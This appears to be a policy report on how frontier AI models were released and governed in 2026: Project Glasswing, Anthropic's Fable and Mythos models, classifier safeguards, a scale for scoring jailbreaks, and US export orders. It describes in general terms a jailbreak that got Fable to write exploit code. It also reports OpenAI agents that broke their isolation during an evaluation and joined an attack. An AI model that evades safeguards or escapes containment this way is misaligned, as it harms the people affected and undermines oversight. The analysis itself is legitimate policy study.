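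EFAI's founders want breakthroughs "beyond large language models", the type of AI behind today's chatbots. They also want to keep researchers in Europe and help new companies get started. EFAI doesn't claim that it will outcompete others through scale, but a laboratory with 11,400 chips can do a lot of useful research. If it found a much more efficient way to train AI, its commitment to open science would let developers with 200 times the computing power use the discovery too. EFAI could then improve AI for everyone without giving Europe control over the most advanced systems.

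The EU's seven planned AI gigafactories would more than double the capacity of its existing network of 19 AI data centres. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Each site would have at least 100,000 chips, making 700,000 or more in total. This would still be fewer than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, although more advanced chips could make up some of the difference. Many companies and researchers will share the chips, so no single project will have all of them.

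Much of the money is still uncertain. Only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed when bidding opened in July 2026, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). Open Future complains in *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* (2026) that the EU tends to announce large AI budgets by repackaging funds it has already promised. In November the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for €500 billion of European investment in computing power, according to *Von der Leyen* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T. That would be closer to what frontier AI requires, but it is a target for investors and governments and has no budget yet.

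The European Commission is also supporting a more conventional attempt at a large model. It chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, or weights, a size the Commission associates with the world's most advanced systems. But parameter count is a poor guide to ability, which also depends on the data, the training methods and how much computing power the developer uses.

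Some European experts have concluded that their governments should concentrate on securing access to foreign models rather than on a European frontier project. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) considers both options and focuses on access because a successful frontier project would be extremely expensive.

The Nobel laureate economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager are among the people behind *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* (2026). They want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2030, about three times the EU's share in the Oxford memo. The strategy treats a European frontier model as the costlier of two routes to the same end. More data centres would help with either, because European countries could use them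 to run foreign models on their own soil, or to train a competitive model if EFAI or EUROPA finds a cheaper way to do it.

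## Release through a company's servers: vetted users first, then the public

European governments that settle for access to foreign models depend on how the developers release them. In 2026, developers usually released their most capable systems in stages through their own servers. A small group of vetted users got the model first, and the public got it later, often in a restricted version.

### Staged release before 2026

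OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that OpenAI published four versions over nine months, each larger than the last, while it studied the risks with outside partners. The smallest had 124 million parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped staged release would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

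Research between the stages of GPT-2's release influenced OpenAI's decision to publish the full model in November 2019. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other groups had already published larger models, but OpenAI finished its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

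The lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay worked, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

The staged release of GPT-2 ended with weights that anyone could download. Stability AI planned a similar release in 2022 for its image generator, Stable Diffusion, which it first offered only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later. The programmes of 2026 stage access by user instead of by model size, and they don't include publishing the weights.

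### Who got into Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

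Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, all American: the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Apple and Cisco. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

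Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each maintained code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had mostly lacked.

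Anthropic has not said how many members are outside the United States. The new members came from more than 15 countries, so at least 15 of the roughly 200 organisations must be foreign, and probably more are. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list that includes eight European countries, among them France, Germany and Sweden, as well as Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The South Korean outlet Digital Today names Samsung, SK Hynix and SKT as members. All the listed countries have good relations with the United States, so a hospital network in another country would have had to rely on its software suppliers being members.

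Vetting did not keep out all unapproved users. Urwin (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, recounts a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord group used a contractor's credentials to reach Mythos Preview through an outside vendor on the day of its launch. Anthropic found no evidence that they had reached its own systems. Each new member or supplier adds accounts that someone could steal or misuse, so a programme with 200 members is harder to guard than one with 50.

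OpenAI's comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, relies more on verifying people's identity. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access in May 2026:

- The ordinary GPT-5.5, with standard safeguards, was open to everyone.
- Verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works.
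- GPT-5.5-Cyber was for a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure, who could use it to test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Safeguards still blocked verified users from stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems. OpenAI also required the accounts with the most freedom to have stronger protection against phishing.

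OpenAI seems to have admitted more people than Anthropic did. Neowin reports that OpenAI opened an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of developers, although Urwin says only a few organisations got it. In October 2026 Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by creating three tiers of its own, which any security team could apply to. Glasswing's members moved into the tier called Specialized Access.

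### Why defenders get a head start

An attacker who finds a software flaw can exploit it until users install a patch. Before they can do that, someone else has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and report it privately to the software's maintainers, who then write and publish the patch. By convention, whoever reports the flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

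Glasswing was supposed to get as many flaws as possible through this process before attackers had a model as good as Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

The head start may have been shorter. A month after Anthropic's announcement, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber performed about as well as Mythos on tests of cyberattacks, though OpenAI also restricted that model. Open models are a greater concern because nobody vets their users. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between August and November 2026.

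Patches can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the Windows kernel. A company that takes a month to install updates is therefore in more danger than it used to be, even if the software's maker patched the flaw promptly.

Glasswing's early results were impressive for organisations working on their own code. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. However, partners decide what to publish about their own software, so outsiders cannot check most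 of these results. Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, offers a better test.

### What happened to the flaws

Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. Its dashboard, as Anthropic (2026) updated it on 2 November, and the ledger of individual findings behind it give these figures:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
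| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 217 |

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). As Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports, he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The share fixed is

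217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4%

Anthropic's own count of patches gives a higher figure:

629 / 5,087 ≈ 12%

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the difference to what each number includes. Anthropic's 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, but only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The ledger also seems to lag behind. Garrity found only 15 additional fixes there between early September and early November, while Anthropic's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 in that time. The 12% figure is therefore probably more accurate, but it is still low.

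This is partly because many of the reports are recent. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in those two months, and maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest. But that can't be the only reason, because the ledger already listed about 2,300 flaws as reported or fixed in early September. Even if all 629 patches were for those older reports, they would cover only 27% of them. In May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, Anthropic said it expected many more patches soon.

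Maintainers are short of time, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. In October the company began offering open-source projects a scanner that can send them unchecked findings, which shifts work from Anthropic's reviewers to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 published so far, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity flaws; nine are still to be assessed. Anthropic's confirmation rate of 94% is much higher, but it covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms have checked. Claude's severity ratings are also inflated. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

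The ledger covers only part of Glasswing. It omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox outnumber all the fixes marked in the ledger. People also patch faster when they own the code and employ the staff to do it. Businesses using Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim about its own systems. So large companies with security teams probably gained a good deal from the head start, while much of the open-source software that everyone shares remained unpatched.

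VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws aren't very dangerous, but it could also mean that defenders fixed them first. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone but doesn't make its counts wrong. The 1,654 findings marked as duplicates are more informative, because someone else had found the same flaws. This makes Mythos look less special, but it also suggests that attackers could find them.

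Patching faster has its own dangers. Over six days in November 2026, Microsoft, the US air traffic system, several large banks and the National Security Agency's classified network suffered outages. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) cites a report that bank executives and the agency blamed the outages on hurried fixes to flaws that AI models had found. The report relies on three anonymous sources, so the cause is uncertain. *'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio saying the country was "not under systemic attack", which is at least consistent with the report. If the report is right, giving defenders more flaws to fix without more time to test the fixes can cause some of the disruption that Glasswing was meant to prevent. Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure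 period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, which will add to the pressure to patch quickly.

### One model, two products

Anthropic always intended to sell models of this class to the public once it could prevent misuse. On 22 May it wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards, and on 2 June that it had "yet to develop" them. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to Glasswing's members.

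The two products share one model and differ only in their safeguards. Glasswing's members got a version without the restrictions on hacking. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version that would answer questions about biology and chemistry but keep the hacking restrictions. A company can therefore match each group's access to its work without training separate models.

The speed of the change could raise suspicion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that it came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its share sale. Anthropic attributes the speed to doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Both the share sale and the added staff may have played a part. The safeguards are better evidence of whether the release was premature than the dates are.

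### Classifiers and the safety margin

Fable's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor what users ask and what the model writes. If a classifier detects a request for help with hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, Fable doesn't answer. In June, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic also trains Fable to refuse dangerous requests, and keeps records of all use for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many conversations.

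Dangerous and harmless requests often look alike. A company's security team and a criminal may both ask where a program is vulnerable. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests it believes are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says Fable's margin was much larger than any earlier model's.

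Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 2% of the rest. It would block

100 × 0.99 = 99 harmful requests

999,900 × 0.02 ≈ 20,000 harmless ones

so about 200 legitimate requests would fail for every harmful one. These numbers are invented, but the problem affects any filter that looks for something rare.

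Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions, but the rate varies widely between users. Someone who drafts contracts may never notice the classifiers, while a biologist or security tester could run into them all day. Users outside the restricted fields appear to lose little. On one test of scientific research in November, Anthropic recorded 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, with the gap coming from tasks that the safeguards interrupted.

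Anthropic also uses classifiers to protect its position as a developer. Blocking distillation makes it harder for others to copy Fable's abilities, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable also gives weaker answers about building cutting-edge AI. Both measures have a safety rationale, since a copy might lack safeguards, but they also hinder Anthropic's competitors.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

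People can sometimes get past classifiers with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant, so it matters how much a particular jailbreak unlocks. It distinguishes three kinds:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers should have blocked, but only within the safety margin, where the answer is unlikely to do harm.
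- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous ability.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities with a single technique.

Before Fable 5's release, testers in a programme that paid for successful attempts spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. By 30 June nobody had reported a complete one to Anthropic. These results show that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but a criminal who found one would have reason not to report it.

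Researchers at Amazon used a lesser jailbreak to get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led to the US order that took both models offline. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming.

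This dispute convinced Anthropic that the industry needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a score with four parts:

1. Capability gain: how much further the jailbreak takes a user than existing tools, including weaker models, already could.
2. Breadth: how many different harmful tasks the same technique works for.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
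4. Discoverability: how easily someone could learn the technique.

The first part of this scale measures marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on it. Marginal risk is a sensible place to start, because blocking an answer that people can get elsewhere does little good. But the jailbreak's score would fall over time as competitors released stronger models, even if the damage it could do stayed the same.

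The June proposal doesn't specify how to combine the four parts, and the method chosen could change how jailbreaks rank. A jailbreak that helped with one crucial step in making a biological weapon would score very high on capability gain and very low on breadth. A simple average could rank it below a technique that gave slight help with many ordinary cyberattacks. One remedy would be to treat a very high capability gain as severe on its own. Discoverability can also change suddenly, when someone posts a secret technique online.

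The companies that sell these models are writing the scale, and they lose money when a high score forces them to restrict a product. But they also know the most about jailbreaks, so a government agency could let them draft the scale and then assign the scores itself.

### Who gains from a limited release

When a company chooses its first users, it gives them better protection than everyone else. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, several of which invest in Anthropic or sell it computing power. US officials also influenced the selection, advocating for large banks but not smaller ones. Urwin reports that JPMorganChase was the only large bank on the original list, and that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup gained access at the officials' urging.

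Starting with large companies makes sense because a fix in Windows or Apple's software protects everyone who installs it. A shop that uses a partner's payment system benefits without using Mythos itself. But these fixes cover only software that the partners maintain. A small company with its own code gained nothing directly, and for the first weeks confidentiality agreements prevented partners from sharing their findings with it. Anthropic relaxed those agreements in May.

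In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. The board would give early access to users the developer might overlook, and it would protect auditors who fear that a critical report will lose them their access. That fear is still reasonable. Whatever the reason, AISI was left out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, and it had no right to insist on taking part. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large projects like Glasswing. Its October tiers replaced invitations with applications, which is fairer, but Anthropic still judges the applications.

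A board would also have drawbacks. It would need to understand both the model and the software at risk, and each week it spent choosing members would shorten the defenders' head start. It might work best if it set the criteria before a model was ready and heard appeals afterwards, leaving the company to make the first decisions.

Researchers outside the programme also struggle to check a company's claims. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He particularly objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details. The ledger partly meets this objection by including a hash for each finding, which is a string of characters calculated from the finding's details. When Anthropic later publishes those details, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm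 that the company hasn't altered them. However, the hashes can't show that a finding is important, and they give no information about flaws in the partners' own products.

Sam Altman similarly accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". A company can profit from describing its product as too dangerous to sell, and Anthropic received enormous publicity shortly before it went public. But OpenAI then restricted access to its own security models. Independent evidence also supports Anthropic's main claim. The British government told businesses that Mythos Preview was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had previously tested. Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Schneier could still be right that other models find flaws equally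 well, because carrying out a whole attack takes more than finding a flaw.

The company's caution has marketing value whether or not it was justified, so outsiders have reason to demand evidence of danger from the company as well as evidence of safety.

### Models that only the developer uses

Vetting outside users does not address risks inside the company, where models can cause harm without any customer misusing them. METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, published that August, found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had communicated and joined the attack during an evaluation, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

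Staff also tend to use models earlier and with fewer restrictions than customers do. Anthropic and several partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before Anthropic officially announced it, and Fable came out two months later. Anthropic's protein designers were using Mythos 5 for the kind of biology that Fable passed to a weaker model, and the company says Mythos 5 made parts of their drug design work about ten times faster.

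Some delay before release is necessary, since a company has to run a model to test its safeguards. A long delay gives defenders more time. But until release, only the developer can use the system for research, for business or to build its successor. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research as much as METR estimates, a few months of exclusive use are worth more than they were a year earlier, and competitors may find it harder to catch up. Davidson and colleagues describe exclusive access to hacking and planning abilities as one route to a coup.

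The delay also means that a government that judges AI by the models on sale will underestimate what companies already have, as will a business planning its defences. Anthropic has promised to give designated US government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards before a broad release. But the promise is tied to release, and a company could use a model internally for months before planning to release anything. To catch problems like the one at OpenAI, outside testing would need to begin when staff start using a model for important work.

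## Governments deciding who may use a model, at home and abroad

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided who could use their models, although officials sometimes pressed them to give a particular bank access. That month the US government took over some of those decisions. It made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to launch a new model to a short list of customers. The government used laws that Congress wrote mainly for goods, software and technical designs, and lawyers disagree about whether those laws apply to a model that people use over the internet.

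### Export letters and voluntary tests

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American products and know-how need an export licence. It usually changes its rules in public, after inviting comments. But it can also privately tell one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence immediately. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model before June 2026.

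Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a programmer from India on a temporary visa reads controlled source code in California, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have dealt with AI more directly, by adding model weights to the list of controlled items and capping chip exports to particular countries. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this left the control list without an entry for weights, which may be why Commerce resorted to a letter a year later.

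President Trump's own executive order on frontier models took a voluntary approach. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, he gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
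2. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the vetted release, so the public could wait much longer than that. The order also told Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This partly answers the complaint that early access favours large companies. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May.

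The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

- **9 June.** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing.
- **12 June.** At 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.
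- **26 June.** The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, cites an unnamed source who put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions.
- **30 June.** The government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including the foreign ones.

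As written, the order would have kept Fable available to Americans and closed it to foreigners, an arrangement no developer had tried with a frontier model. It became a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic didn't know who its users were. A company that verified nationality could have obeyed without losing its American customers. Such checks would make a future order less disruptive at home, but would also make it easier for the US government to cut off foreigners alone, because fewer American voters and businesses would complain.

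### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government's case begins with the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found. David Sacks, who still advises Trump on technology, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only after it refused.

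The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee in July. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the technical assessment was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

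Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. Weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic also reports that all eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce Fable's exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could download Kimi K2.7 instead.

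Anthropic had a stake in this result, but outside experts mostly agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes him saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

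However, Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's testers obtained, and a determined attacker might have taken the same technique further. Apart from its safeguards, Fable is the same model as Mythos 5. Officials heard about a jailbreak within three days of the launch and couldn't immediately tell how much it would unlock. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later.

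This is a reasonable policy for a short time. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm it would do during the suspension if the model stayed online, and *C* the cost of the suspension. Suspending the model is worthwhile if

p × H > C

On 12 June officials knew little, so they could defend a high value of *p*. As tests showed that weaker models gave the same results, both *p* and the extra harm from Fable should have fallen. A weekend pause is therefore much easier to justify than an 18-day one.

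The order also matched the danger poorly. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, then applied it to all foreigners, including citizens of US allies. The order didn't cover American criminals, who could use the same jailbreak. When the government relented on 26 June, it restored the model that had fewer safeguards and left the heavily restricted one offline. That makes sense only if officials cared more about knowing who the users were than about what the model could do.

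Some critics suspected that the government's dispute with Anthropic motivated the export order. The Pentagon had been fighting the company in court since early 2026 over the Pentagon's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. At the time, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. Its treatment of OpenAI two weeks later weakens this suspicion somewhat, though OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch.

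### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Export law applies most naturally to model weights, which Fable's users never receive. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

Commerce could instead argue that a model's answers are exports. BIS regulates information that people need to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. But the letter restricted the two models as a whole and didn't identify any dangerous category of answers. To justify a complete ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

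The broadest theory is that a foreigner's use of a model counts as an export, which the *Harvard Law Review* essay considers "a considerable stretch". BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as releasing it. Commerce might reply that a competitor can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. This comparison may understate Commerce's case, because distillation can work with surprisingly few of a model's answers.

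In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The vote suggests that many members doubted whether existing law covered such use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the June order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, leaving the legal question open.

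### The customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave access to about 20 government-approved customers. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials reviewed the customers one at a time. OpenAI said the most capable version, Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. It acknowledged that combining Sol with other tools might create unforeseen risks.

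OpenAI complied but said this process should not become "the long-term default". Sam Altman accepted extensive safety testing but said he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers". His distinction is useful because officials can test a model without deciding which hospital or software company gets it first. Still, if a model is too dangerous for the public, someone has to choose the early users, and Anthropic had been choosing its own since April with little outside scrutiny.

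CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6, and Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch and well within the 30 days in Trump's order.

Later that month, CNBC reported that officials were also deciding who could use other frontier models (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Two unnamed people told CNBC that, under a scheme called Gold Eagle, Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in their security programmes. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

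The White House may be right that no law forced the companies to take part, but the companies had good reason to fear refusing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June order. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this threat made the scheme voluntary "in name only". The think tank is openly hostile to Trump, but Kessler's testimony supports this part of its argument.

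### A framework that the public cannot read

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and showed it to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its contents based on accounts from several people who had heard about it in White House meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so most internal use could happen before the review begins.

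The framework excludes open models and says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. The exclusion avoids a rule that the government couldn't enforce against copies people had already downloaded. But a closed model could go through a month of review while an open model with the same abilities went through none.

The White House decided not to publish the framework, and it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or who counted as a trusted partner. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes how a coalition from the left and right called for the framework's publication, partly because the large companies had seen it and most open-source developers had not. Keeping the hacking tests classified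 may be justified, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Publishing the rules about deadlines, appeals and the choice of partners wouldn't carry the same risks.

### What applied in December 2026

By early December, the US government could test models, pressure developers and restrict foreigners' access, but Congress had not passed a law letting an agency block a dangerous model for everyone.

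| Measure | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Makes one company get a licence before giving foreigners access | Available, though its reach over hosted models is disputed |
| June order and August framework | Offer testing before release and joint selection of early users | Voluntary on paper |
| External safety auditors | A White House task force wants every frontier developer to hire them | Deadline of 31 December |
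| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Would let the government block dangerous models | Not yet law |

The auditors' deadline came from the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach, which suggests informal approval continued after the summer.

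None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In September, by contrast, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that combined a power to block models with limits on state regulation. A different House proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, but only in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

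### China's rules and rented chips

Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, sees the United States and China both tightening control of frontier models. The June order targeted foreigners who wanted to use an American model, while China's main rules concern what its own public can use. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion. The measures also set political limits on what a chatbot may write. They don't apply to services offered only abroad, and Chinese developers have continued to publish weights that foreigners can download.

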